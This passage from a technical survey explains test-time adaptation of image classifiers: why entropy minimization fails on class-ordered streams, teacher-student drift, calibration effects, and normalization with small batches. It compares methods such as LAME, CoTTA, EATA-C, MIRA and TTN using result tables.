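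A third assumption behind resetting is that the network has learned nothing worth keeping. If a camera's lens were permanently scratched, the network would lose a useful adaptation every 1,000 batches and have to learn it again. Resets also discard useful adaptations when conditions return, as rain and darkness do for a car. Maharana and colleagues describe newer tests with recurring conditions, in which a method should recognize an old condition and reuse what it learned.

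### How one class pushes the boundary past another

In *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) explain why class order is so harmful to entropy minimization. A prediction becomes more confident as the image moves away from the decision boundary. If a batch contains only one class, the easiest way to lower the entropy is to move the boundary away from that class, and the batch has no images from the other side of the boundary.

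Suppose a single feature separates red images, centred at −2, from green ones, centred at +2, with the boundary at 0. Let the logit for red be the distance to the left of the boundary. A typical red image then has a 88% probability of being red and an entropy of 0.37. After several batches of only red images, the boundary has moved to +3. The typical red image now has a probability of 99% and an entropy of 0.04, so the adaptation appears to be working when judged by entropy. But a typical green image, at +2, is now on the red side of the boundary, and the network will classify it as red with 73% confidence.

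The failure is hard to notice without labels. Boudiaf and colleagues ran entropy minimization on a class-ordered stream with three learning rates. Entropy fell in all three runs, but accuracy collapsed in two, with no useful warning in the entropy curves.

They then tested whether settings chosen for one kind of stream work on another. They built 12 scenarios from three versions of ImageNet, with balanced or unbalanced classes and with shuffled or ordered images. They tuned Tent on each scenario and applied the chosen settings to all 12. In the worst case, the best settings for one scenario reduced accuracy by 66 percentage points in another, compared with no adaptation. The largest losses occurred on ordered and unbalanced streams.

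### Correcting the outputs instead of the parameters

Their own method, LAME, leaves the network alone and adjusts only its predictions. It assumes that images with similar features probably belong to the same class. Let $q_i$ be the network's probabilities for image $i$, $\tilde z_i$ the corrected probabilities, and $w_{ij}$ the similarity between the features of images $i$ and $j$. For each batch, LAME minimizes

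$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(\tilde z_i\,\|\,q_i)-\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,\tilde z_i^{\top}\tilde z_j .$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes departures from the network's own prediction. The second rewards agreement between similar images. LAME solves this by repeating one update until the values settle:

$$\tilde z_{ik}\;\propto\; q_{ik}\,\exp\Bigl(\sum_j w_{ij}\,\tilde z_{jk}\Bigr).$$

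Suppose the network gives an image 45% for cat and 55% for dog, and gives two similar images, each with a weight of 0.5, 90% for cat and 10% for dog. Counting only these two neighbours, the first image's score is 0.45 × e^0.9 ≈ 1.11 for cat and 0.55 × e^0.1 ≈ 0.61 for dog. After one update, its probability for cat is therefore 65%.

Class order helps LAME because, in a batch full of cats, each image has many neighbours of the right class. LAME changes no parameters, so a mistake in one batch can't affect the next. It also has no learning rate to choose and needs about half the time and memory of methods that update the network.

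The next table shows average accuracy over seven test scenarios, three of them class-ordered. For each method, Boudiaf and colleagues chose one group of settings on the first network and kept it for the others.

| Network | No adaptation | Tent | LAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original release | 52.1% | 49.7% | 55.7% |
| ResNet-50, Torchvision release | 53.4% | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| Vision transformer | 67.7% | 54.0% | 71.2% |

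Tent lost more than 20 points when the only change was a different release of the same architecture. LAME gained about four points on each network, mainly from the class-ordered scenarios, where its gains averaged 6.7 points and reached 15 on ImageNet-V2. On balanced, shuffled images, LAME did not help and sometimes lost about half a point.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages Tent. These scenarios treated images grouped by corruption as an ordered stream, so the shuffled version of ImageNet-C presumably mixed corruptions within each batch, which harms Tent for separate reasons. The averages therefore don't contradict Tent's gains on the standard benchmark.

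### Tuning, starting networks and types of shift

When settings don't transfer, users can't easily find new ones. In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied only the learning rate and the number of updates per batch on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. Poor choices lowered accuracy by up to 59.2 points for Tent and 64.4 for SHOT, which updates the network's filters to make predictions confident on each image but varied across images. With more updates per batch, SHOT's accuracy rose from 69.2% to 70.9%, then fell to 68.4% as the network overfitted to earlier batches.

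Tuning was not straightforward even with true labels. When Zhao and colleagues used them to choose the best stopping point for each batch, the network became more dependent on earlier batches. The parameters that are best for the current batch can be a poor starting point for the next one.

They also found that adaptation depends heavily on the starting network's accuracy and features. Training with data augmentation, which usually makes a network more robust, hurt adaptation. But in the tests by Schneider and colleagues, the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix was still far more accurate than an ordinary one after re-estimation, even though it gained less from it.

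The methods also did poorly on label shift and on changes in misleading correlations, even with the best settings and a suitable network. An example of a misleading correlation is when a network learns to recognize water birds by the water behind them and is then tested on images of them on land. The objective of making its predictions more confident does not penalize relying on the background.

### Choosing settings without test labels

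Published results often leave out how the researchers chose their settings. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) compares five rules for choosing settings without test labels, using seven methods, five datasets and batches of ten. The source accuracy rule selects the settings that leave the adapted network most accurate on its original kind of data. A second rule copies the settings that worked best on another dataset. The consistency rule favours settings that make the network give similar answers for altered copies of an image, and the neighbourhood density rule favours those that make its features form tight groups. The entropy rule selects the settings that give the lowest entropy. The table shows the resulting accuracy on the severely corrupted CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C.

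| Settings chosen by | Tent, CIFAR-100-C | EATA, CIFAR-100-C | Tent, ImageNet-C | EATA, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 59.9% | 61.8% | 28.0% | 28.9% |
| Another dataset | 59.6% | 61.9% | 31.1% | 14.6% |
| Consistency | 59.6% | 58.6% | 29.8% | 23.4% |
| Neighbourhood density | 40.8% | 39.4% | 28.0% | 19.3% |
| Lowest entropy | 5.3% | 21.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 100 test labels | 59.2% | 62.0% | 30.3% | 32.3% |
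| All test labels | 60.2% | 62.4% | 31.4% | 36.0% |
| No adaptation | 53.6% | 53.6% | 18.0% | 18.0% |

Choosing the run with the lowest entropy fails badly because Tent and EATA already minimize entropy, so this rule selects whichever run has collapsed furthest. No other rule was best everywhere. Choosing by source accuracy reliably avoided the failed runs but seldom found the best one, and it requires source data, which many users of a trained network don't have.

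The choice of rule also changes how the methods rank. EATA ranked second of the seven methods when all test labels were available, but below Tent under four of the five label-free rules. EATA has more settings that can be chosen badly, and tuning on the test labels hides this disadvantage.

Settings for Tent that work well on a set of images can fail when the stream is longer. On one pass through CIFAR-100-C, copying the settings from another dataset gave almost the best possible accuracy. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the stream ten times, copying them gave 28.7% accuracy, while the best settings gave 60.4%.

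Labelling 100 test images was the most dependable remedy, usually coming within a point of the best result. LAME and MEMO avoid tuning but have other drawbacks. LAME scored 17.7% on ImageNet-C, slightly below the score without adaptation, because correcting the outputs can't repair features that noise has damaged. MEMO adapts to several altered copies of one image and resets before the next, so its errors can't build up. It scored between 22.6% and 24.4% on ImageNet-C under all five rules. But Sójka and colleagues found that MEMO took 508 seconds to process 10,000 CIFAR-10-C images, compared with 3.4 seconds without adaptation.

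### RoTTA: changing corruptions and correlated classes

CCC changes the corruption but shuffles the classes, while many of LAME's tests order the classes but keep the kind of image fixed. In video from a car's camera, the weather changes and consecutive frames show much the same objects. RoTTA, a method from 2023, came with a test setting that combines changing corruptions with ordered classes. Maharana and colleagues describe it as applying the corruptions one after another and drawing the class proportions in each batch from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random proportions. The batches range from dominated by one class when the distribution's parameter $\delta$ is small to nearly balanced when it is large.

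RoTTA is designed to balance the long memory needed for class-ordered streams against a quick response to new corruptions. Like NOTE, it stores test images in a memory balanced across predicted classes and updates its normalization statistics gradually. To update the parameters, it uses two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. The student is trained to match the teacher's predictions on the stored images, with weights that depend on how long each image has been in memory. The teacher's parameters then move slightly towards the student's.

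### When the teacher follows the student

CoTTA uses the same arrangement, and it has become one of the most common in continual adaptation. After each update the teacher's parameters become

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow\beta\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}+(1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{student}},$$

usually with $\beta=0.999$. Averaging smooths out individual mistakes, which should keep the teacher's predictions reliable. Sójka and colleagues argue that it only postpones the trouble. The share of the original parameters in the teacher is $\beta^n$ after $n$ updates. One pass through ImageNet-C, at 5,000 images per corruption and 64 per batch, leaves a share of 31%, and three passes leave 3%. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their errors, and it passes those errors on to the next student.

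The proposed remedy is to set $\beta=1$, which keeps the teacher's parameters fixed. The student can still improve on the teacher because the two receive different versions of each image. The next table gives the results for a ResNet-50 with batches of 64. AdaContrast trains the network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image.

| Method | ImageNet-C, once | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC medium |
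|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Re-estimated | 31.4% | 31.4% | 27.3% |
| EATA | 42.0% | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| RDumb | 40.0% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| RoTTA | 32.4% | 13.2% | 1.1% |
| RoTTA, frozen teacher | 30.6% | 32.9% | 21.7% |
| AdaContrast | 34.8% | 18.8% | 2.4% |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 35.1% | 40.4% | 23.6% |
| CoTTA | 36.8% | 52.8% | 8.3% |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 31.7% | 35.4% | 26.3% |

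Sójka and colleagues tested four methods on five long streams at two batch sizes. The original versions ended at least one point below the unadapted network in 21 of the 40 cases, compared with three for versions with a frozen teacher. They also measured the share of images that the unadapted network classified correctly and the adapted one did not. This share rose over time in most experiments with a moving teacher and stayed level with a frozen one.

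Freezing the teacher prevents the worst outcomes, but it doesn't make these methods the best choice for changing corruptions. On CCC with batches of 64, all four frozen versions scored below plain re-estimation, while RDumb scored about ten points above re-estimation. The frozen versions did better elsewhere. On DomainNet-126 repeated 20 times, AdaContrast with a frozen teacher reached 64.4%, compared with 59.0% for RDumb and 54.4% for re-estimation.

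CoTTA's 52.8% shows how much accuracy a method can lose by freezing its teacher, though the figure may overstate CoTTA's performance. The repeated stream contains the same images 20 times, so the network can benefit from processing them again. CCC keeps changing the crops and the combinations of corruptions, and CoTTA fell to 8.3% on it.

These results conflict with the survey by Maharana and colleagues, also from 2026, which describes CoTTA, PETAL (a variant of CoTTA) and RoTTA as stable over many rounds. On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA was stable, scoring 80.9% on one pass and 82.3% over 20. But CoTTA fell from 82.2% to 56.0% and PETAL from 76.6% to 56.3%, both slightly below the score without adaptation. The survey describes long runs of ten rounds, which may be too few to show the full decline.

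Maharana and colleagues point out that the standard protocol presents corruptions in a fixed order and for equal lengths of time, a regularity that methods can implicitly exploit. Most methods have no published results on streams where corruptions last for varying periods and return unpredictably, and those that do generally perform worse on them. Accuracy also fell when Sójka and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10-C more strongly by class, though less for the frozen-teacher versions than for the originals.

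## What adaptation does to calibration

On corrupted images, re-estimation usually raises accuracy more than confidence, so calibration improves. Entropy minimization, by contrast, directly trains the network to be more confident, whether or not its accuracy rises as much.

### ECE and Brier score after re-estimation

Burns and Steinhardt measured ECE in the same tests that showed the effect of training augmentation on accuracy. The table gives ECE in percent.

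| Test images | No adaptation | Re-estimated | Re-estimated with training augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 21.5% | 11.3% | 11.7% |
| TinyImageNet-C | 25.0% | 15.2% | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 12.0% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 30.9% | 12.9% | 14.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.9% |

Re-estimating the batch normalization statistics roughly halved expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10-C and more than halved it on ImageNet-C, but hardly changed it on the natural photographs of ImageNet-V2. Burns and Steinhardt adapted to each corruption and severity separately on the corruption benchmarks.

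Much of the improvement in calibration on CIFAR-10-C comes from higher accuracy. If a network is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence stayed near 94% while accuracy rose from 72.3% to 83.6%. On Stylized ImageNet, the same assumption implies that average confidence fell from about 38% to 23%, while accuracy rose only from 7.1% to 10.2%.

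The effect also varies by corruption. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, measured it for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Re-estimation lowered ECE on 13 of the 15 corruptions, with the largest drop on snow, from 25.3% to 1.1%. It raised ECE on defocus blur (from 1.8% to 3.0%) and contrast (from 6.7% to 7.6%).

Nado and colleagues also plotted Brier scores on corrupted images, which were lower after re-estimation. They combined the method with ensembles, which average the predictions of ten networks trained from different random seeds. On CIFAR-10-C, the Brier score of an ensemble with batch statistics hardly changed as the corruptions became more severe.

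On ImageNet-C, an ensemble with re-estimated batch statistics had the best accuracy and Brier score but a higher ECE than an ensemble with training statistics. Nado and colleagues suspect that the higher ECE comes from using 30 confidence bins. Underconfidence is another possible cause, because averaging several networks lowers confidence and re-estimating the statistics can lower it further. ECE alone doesn't show whether a model is underconfident or overconfident.

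### Less certain predictions and the temperature comparison

Moving activations back into the training range isn't enough to make predictions well calibrated, because the corrected activations could land where the network is very confident in the wrong class. Nado and colleagues found that they tend to land where predictions are uncertain. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C was slightly less confident with batch statistics than with training statistics, and its predictions at a given confidence were more often correct. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C, the training statistics produced many logits of larger magnitude, which lead to more confident predictions.

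Nado and colleagues compare the variance in batch normalization to the temperature in temperature scaling, a standard way to calibrate a finished network. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before computing the probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 67% at $T=1$ and 51% at $T=2$. Practitioners usually choose $T$ on labelled validation images and then keep it fixed.

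Batch normalization divides each channel by $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$. If a corruption doubles a channel's standard deviation, dividing by the batch value instead of the training value halves the normalized activations. This resembles temperature scaling with a temperature of 2, except that the layer computes the value from each batch without labels. The effective temperature can also be below 1, for example in edge-detecting channels when the images are blurred.

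To test the comparison, Nado and colleagues varied $\epsilon$, which sets a minimum for the denominator. Raising it noticeably improved the ECE of single networks on clean test images, which supports the idea that the denominator affects confidence. But accuracy collapsed when they raised $\epsilon$ more than about a hundredfold from its default. Higher values did not help ensembles, perhaps because averaging had already smoothed their predictions.

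They also found that re-estimation beat ordinary temperature scaling on corrupted images, and concluded that setting the temperature for each batch helps. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature, because re-estimation also corrects the means and rescales each channel by a different amount. These changes can alter the predicted class, which temperature scaling cannot do.

### A lower ECE with worse predictions

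On ImageNet-V2, re-estimation improved ECE but made the predictions worse. The table gives Nado and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50, with Brier scores converted to a scale from 0 to 2.

| Network | Statistics | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Training | 62.02% | 0.514 | 8.5% |
| Single | Batch | 58.32% | 0.547 | 6.5% |
| Ensemble of ten | Training | 65.50% | 0.464 | 2.0% |
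| Ensemble of ten | Batch | 62.08% | 0.502 | 2.6% |

If the single network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell by 5.7 points, from about 70.5% to 64.8%, while its accuracy fell by 3.7 points, so the gap between them narrowed. The Brier score worsened because it also reflects how well the predictions separate the classes. For the ensemble, all three measures were worse with batch statistics. On clean ImageNet images, batch statistics also gave the single network slightly lower accuracy, a slightly worse Brier score and a better ECE.

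A better calibration score can mean little when a network is nearly always wrong, as on ImageNet-A. Re-estimating the batch normalization statistics lowered ECE there from 40.7% to 29.0% and the Brier score from 1.252 to 1.148, but accuracy stayed below 2%. A model that gave each of the 1,000 classes the same probability would have a Brier score of 0.999, which is better than the network's score before or after adaptation.

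One measure can improve while another gets worse on corrupted images too. On ImageNet-C, Nado and colleagues found that ECE rose slightly as batches grew beyond 100 images, while accuracy and the Brier score kept improving. When they compared normalization layers on CIFAR-10-C, instance normalization with a large $\epsilon$ had a lower ECE than re-estimated batch normalization but notably lower accuracy. ECE is therefore hard to interpret without accuracy and a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

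### Why minimizing entropy raises confidence too far

Suppose a network assigns a probability of $p$ to its chosen class on a group of two-class images and is right on 70% of them. Training with labels normally minimizes the cross-entropy, which for this group averages

$$-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p).$$

This is lowest at $p=0.7$, where confidence matches accuracy. Without labels, entropy minimization uses the network's own probabilities in place of the true frequencies:

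$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

For a network whose confidence $p$ starts at 0.7, the entropy loss keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1, so nothing in the loss stops confidence at the level that matches accuracy. If accuracy stays at 70%, raising confidence from 0.7 to 0.99 lowers the entropy from 0.61 to 0.06 but raises the cross-entropy from 0.61 to 1.39 and ECE from 0 to 29%.

In practice, accuracy often rises too, which offsets some of the extra confidence. The table shows average results from Tan and colleagues for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5. They reset Tent before each corruption but ran EATA, CoTTA and their own method, EATA-C, through all 15 without resets.

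| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| Re-estimated | 33.7% | 2.7% |
| Tent | 43.1% | 8.5% |
| CoTTA | 38.8% | 29.3% |
| EATA | 48.4% | 14.3% |
| EATA-C | 49.5% | 5.7% |

Tent was better calibrated than the unadapted network, but its ECE was three times that of re-estimation alone. *MIRA* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why Tent can still improve on no adaptation. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent raised accuracy from 53.6% to 67.8%, while average confidence stayed at 74.6%. Tent's gradient steps increase confidence relative to re-estimation, so comparing Tent only with the unadapted network can hide their effect.

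Entropy minimization doesn't make every network overconfident. When Kim and colleagues tested Tent on fog, it left a ResNet-34 overconfident throughout the stream but an EfficientNet-B0 underconfident. Tan and colleagues found that Tent had a slightly lower ECE than re-estimation on fog, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression, possibly because re-estimation had left the network underconfident and some extra confidence helped. On the contrast corruption, however, Tent's ECE was 21.9%, compared with 7.6% for re-estimation.

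EATA leaves uncertain images out of its updates, but this doesn't prevent overconfidence. Its average ECE can't be compared directly with Tent's because EATA was never reset. The comparison is fairer on Gaussian noise, the first corruption in the stream, where both methods start from the original network. EATA's ECE there was 10.5%, only a little lower than Tent's 11.7%.

In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured calibration error while Tent adapted a network to CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. The error rose steadily as the updates accumulated and had tripled by the end. The corruption never changed, so the updates are the likely cause. They tested only one corruption, but Tan and colleagues observed a similar decline in calibration with a vision transformer on ImageNet-C. After Tent's accuracy had levelled off, further updates made both accuracy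 and calibration worse.

### Calibration when the corruption changes

Calibration can vary over a stream even if the network doesn't adapt. Nam and colleagues ran a fixed network through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and found that ECE, measured over a moving window, fluctuated substantially as the corruptions changed. The first and last 1,000 images both had an ECE of about 20%, but the relationship between confidence and accuracy differed greatly between the two groups. A single temperature chosen in advance would therefore suit some parts of the stream better than others.

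Their remedy, SICL (style invariance as a correctness likelihood), replaces the confidence of each prediction and leaves the network's parameters alone. It assumes that a correct prediction should depend on an image's content and not on its style:

1. It makes 20 altered versions of the image's features by adding random noise to the channel means and standard deviations in an early layer.
2. It measures the share of these versions that keep the original predicted class.
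3. It distorts the normalized features instead, which damages the content, and again measures how often the prediction stays the same.
4. It multiplies the first share by one minus the second.

Suppose 18 of the 20 style changes and 4 of the 20 content changes leave the prediction unchanged. The confidence is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The second factor is meant to lower the confidence of a collapsed network, which might predict the same class whatever the image shows.

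The table gives ECE averaged over adaptation methods and networks. In the changing stream, corruptions arrive in runs of varying length.

| Confidence method | CIFAR-10-C, one corruption | CIFAR-10-C, changing | ImageNet-C, one corruption | ImageNet-C, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature | 21.9% | 18.3% | 17.4% | 15.4% |
| Random dropout | 13.8% | 15.9% | 16.7% | 14.9% |
| SICL | 7.7% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 8.4% |

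SICL improves calibration on both kinds of stream, and its advantage does not depend on a constant corruption. The main comparison omits the adapted networks' uncorrected confidence, so it shows that SICL beats other corrections but not how much it improves on no correction. SICL also adds computation for every image, because it needs extra forward passes through the rest of the network.

### EATA-C: agreement between a network and a smaller copy

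EATA-C changes the training loss so that adaptation creates less overconfidence. It keeps EATA's image filters and its penalty on changing important parameters, but replaces the entropy loss with two other losses. Both use a sub-network made by randomly skipping some of the full network's layers.

The first loss trains the sub-network to match a blend of its own prediction and the full network's prediction:

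$$\mathcal{L}_c=\mathrm{KL}(\hat y_{\text{sub}}\,\|\,\hat y_{\text{blend}}),\qquad
\hat y_{\text{blend}}=\frac{\hat y+(1-p)\,\hat y_{\text{sub}}}{2-p},$$

where $p$ sets the balance between them. If the full network gives an uncertain prediction, this loss rewards the sub-network for being similarly uncertain. Entropy minimization would push the same prediction towards certainty.

EATA-C's second loss lowers the entropy of the sub-network's prediction when the two networks choose the same class and raises it when they disagree, on the theory that images they disagree on are close to a decision boundary. The two networks share their parameters, so improving the sub-network also changes the full one.

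With the ResNet-50, EATA-C reduced EATA's average ECE from 14.3% to 5.7% and raised accuracy by 1.1 points. Plain re-estimation had a lower ECE, at 2.7%, but was almost 16 points less accurate. With a vision transformer, EATA-C reduced EATA's ECE from 14.6% to 5.1% and raised accuracy from 62.6% to 66.7%.

In tests on the vision transformer with a reset before each corruption, the loss that matches the networks' predictions gave 65.6% accuracy and an ECE of 3.3% on its own. The loss that adjusts confidence by agreement gave 53.4% and 4.1% on its own, and the two together gave 65.9% and 2.5%. Most of the accuracy gain therefore comes from matching predictions, while adjusting confidence improves calibration further. Adding the image filters and the penalty saved computation but raised ECE back to 3.3%.

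Tan and colleagues' main results for EATA-C come from a continuous sequence of corruptions, without resetting the model between them, though almost every batch contains only one corruption type. They also tested it with all 15 types shuffled together at severity 5. With the vision transformer, EATA-C reached 60.4% accuracy, compared with 58.2% for EATA, 47.0% for Tent and 39.8% without adaptation. They didn't report ECE for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether EATA-C's better calibration holds when corruptions are mixed.

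### MIRA: testing predictions with small changes to the classifier

Kim and colleagues' method, MIRA, tests how stable each prediction is before using it to update the network. It adds random noise to the final classifier's weights, producing several slightly different classifiers. These all use the same image features, so the rest of the network runs only once for the test.

MIRA measures how much the altered classifiers disagree by mutual information, which is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Suppose one classifier assigns 90% to cat and 10% to dog, and another does the reverse. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, but their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is 0.37. If both classifiers gave an even split, the mutual information would be 0, because they would agree despite being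 uncertain.

For each batch, MIRA looks for the smallest amount of noise that reveals noticeable disagreement while most altered classifiers still choose the same classes. It then minimizes both entropies, giving less weight to images with high disagreement or low confidence. It can be added to existing methods, as in the following results for a ResNeXt on CIFAR-100-C and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

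| Method | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.6% | 21.1% | 17.9% | 15.4% |
| Tent | 67.8% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 4.8% |
| Tent with MIRA | 68.7% | 4.5% | 39.5% | 3.6% |
| EATA | 65.4% | 5.6% | 40.0% | 5.5% |
| EATA with MIRA | 68.5% | 4.0% | 43.2% | 5.3% |

The improvement in ECE is consistent but sometimes small. Most of it comes from minimizing entropy over the altered classifiers rather than from weighting the images. On ImageNet-C with a ResNet-34, Tent had 34.2% accuracy and 6.4% ECE. The unweighted version of MIRA's loss had 36.4% accuracy and 4.4% ECE. Adding the weights raised accuracy to 37.0% and left ECE at 4.4%.

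That experiment also supports the same conclusion as the ImageNet-V2 results. Minimizing the mutual information alone gave the lowest ECE, 3.7%, but accuracy fell to 29.8% and the negative log-likelihood, another proper scoring rule, was worse than Tent's.

Calibration is sensitive to MIRA's settings. When Kim and colleagues varied its two thresholds on CIFAR-100-C, accuracy changed by only 0.16 points, but ECE ranged from 2.9% to 6.8%. Trying fewer noise levels on ImageNet-C raised ECE by 4.3 points and lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. A poor choice would be hard to detect without test labels, because measuring accuracy or ECE requires them. MIRA also improved the calibration of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, compared with Tent, but ECE on CIFAR-100-C was still 40.7%, down from 48.1%.

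Kim and colleagues tested MIRA on changing streams as well as separate corruptions. Adding it to CoTTA on a continual CIFAR-100-C stream lowered ECE from 5.3% to 3.4% and raised accuracy by about one point. Adding it to RoTTA on a dynamic stream lowered ECE from 8.4% to 6.7%. In a second version of the dynamic test, accuracy and ECE improved but negative log-likelihood worsened. These results are evidence that MIRA can handle changes over time, which is a different problem from several corruptions sharing one batch.

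### Dynamic Duos: relying on a second network

If two networks vote and one collapses, the collapsed network may dominate because it is overconfident. To address this, *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (St-Aubin and Shelhamer, 2026) pairs a large network with a smaller one, usually a vision transformer with a ResNet-50, and changes the weight given to each during adaptation.

The pair first divides each network's logits by a fixed temperature, chosen on labelled images from the four held-out corruption types. It then weights the networks by a score that rewards both confident and varied predictions. For a batch of $b$ images and $K$ classes, let $P$ be the table of predicted probabilities, with one row per image. The score is

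$$r=\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{b\,\min(b,K)}},$$

where $\|P\|_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the table's singular values. With four images and four classes, the score is 1 if the network is certain of a different class for each image, 0.5 if it is certain of the same class every time, and 0.25 if every prediction is an even split.

Confidence alone would be a poor guide to which network is more accurate. St-Aubin and Shelhamer correlated the difference in the two networks' scores with the difference in their accuracies. When both networks adapted normally, the rank correlation was 0.62 for average confidence and 0.67 for the nuclear norm score. When they set the learning rates high enough to make both networks collapse, it was −0.68 for confidence and 0.97 for the nuclear norm, so choosing the more confident network would usually have meant choosing the less accurate one.

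With Tent and a reset before each ImageNet-C corruption, the vision transformer and the ResNet-50 scored 42.9% and 43.9% alone, and 52.5% as a pair. Most of that gain comes from using two networks, since the pair scored 52.2% with fixed weights. Changing the weights helps more when a network collapses. It raised the pair's accuracy from 43.2% to 45.8% when the small network was a ConvNeXt, which is less stable. It can't help if both networks fail, as they did on fog, where that pair scored 19.5%.

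For long streams, the method also resets a network when its score drops. On a continuous sequence of the 15 corruptions, the pair with the ResNet-50 scored 54.5% with these resets, 51.7% with a reset every 1,000 steps and 50.4% with none. The tests used five orderings of the corruptions but no batches that mixed them.

St-Aubin and Shelhamer report no ECE or Brier scores, so there is evidence that Dynamic Duos improve accuracy but not that they improve calibration. The fixed temperatures calibrate the pair before adaptation, but entropy minimization may then make both networks more confident than those temperatures allow for. In a class-ordered stream, such as video that shows the same kind of object for several hundred frames, correct predictions will lack variety, so the method could wrongly detect collapse and reset a network that is working well.

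## Small batches and networks without batch normalization

Re-estimating batch normalization statistics can go wrong when the network receives only a few images at a time, even if all the images share one corruption and arrive in random order. Networks that normalize each image separately avoid this problem, but entropy minimization can still make them collapse.

### Why small batches give unreliable statistics

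Suppose a channel's average over the grid varies between images with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of a batch of $n$ images is typically off by $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.07 for 200 images, 0.5 for four and 1 for a single image. Every normalization layer makes this kind of error and passes the result to the next.

Normalizing a batch of one also discards information. The layer subtracts the image's own average from each channel, so the channel's average becomes $\beta_c$ whatever the picture shows. Even in a channel that responds strongly to fur, a dog and a ship come out with the same average, and only the pattern within the grid still differs. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, *TTN* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that batch statistics gave an error of 90% with one image per batch, the same as guessing among ten classes.

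Batch statistics also make each prediction depend on the other images in the batch. If an image with an average of 2 in some channel is in a batch of two, it lies above the batch mean when the other image has an average of 0 (mean 1) and below it when the other has an average of 4 (mean 3). The same image can therefore get different labels in different batches. Replacing one image moves the batch mean by $1/n$ of the difference between the old image's average and the new one's, so the effect is slight in a batch of 200 and large in a batch of two. This dependence also lets a malicious input change the predictions for other images in its batch, which *MedBN* (2024) tries to limit by using the median of the test values instead of the mean.

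### TTN: a separate blend for every channel

The blend that Schneider and colleagues proposed in 2020 gives every channel the same weight, which depends on the batch size. TTN gives each channel its own weight $\alpha$ for the batch statistics $\hat\mu_t,\hat\sigma_t^2$, leaves the rest to the training statistics $\mu_s,\sigma_s^2$, and keeps $\alpha$ fixed at every batch size:

$$\bar\mu=\mu_s+\alpha\,(\hat\mu_t-\mu_s),\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\sigma_s^2+\alpha\,(\hat\sigma_t^2-\sigma_s^2)+\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(\hat\mu_t-\mu_s)^2 .$$

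The last term, which the 2020 blend lacks, accounts for the distance between the two means. In the earlier blending example, the training mean was 0 and the variance 1, the batch mean was 3 and the variance 4, and the batch had a weight of 1/3. With the extra term, the blended mean is still 1, but the blended variance is 4 instead of 2, so a value of 3 normalizes to 1 instead of 1.4.

Lim and colleagues set the weights before deployment, using labelled training images:

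1. They make an altered copy of each image, for example with different colours, and compute the gradient of the loss for each channel's affine parameters on both versions.
2. They give the largest starting weights to the channels whose gradients differ most, because a change in appearance affects these most.
3. They train the weights to give correct predictions on altered images, with a penalty for moving far from the starting values. Everything else in the network stays frozen.

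The weights end up high in the early layers and low in the later ones. This agrees with the tests on unbalanced classes, where re-estimating the later layers caused most of the drop in performance.

The table shows error rates at severity 5 for a 40-layer network whose error without adaptation was 18.3% on CIFAR-10-C and 46.8% on CIFAR-100-C.

| Images per batch | CIFAR-10-C, batch statistics | CIFAR-10-C, 2020 blend | CIFAR-10-C, TTN | CIFAR-100-C, batch statistics | CIFAR-100-C, 2020 blend | CIFAR-100-C, TTN |
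|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14.5% | 12.2% | 11.7% | 39.3% | 36.6% | 35.6% |
| 16 | 17.1% | 12.9% | 12.1% | 44.0% | 38.2% | 36.7% |
| 4 | 26.3% | 14.5% | 13.9% | 59.1% | 41.2% | 41.1% |
| 2 | 35.7% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 80.7% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 16.1% | 18.0% | 99.0% | 44.0% | 57.7% |

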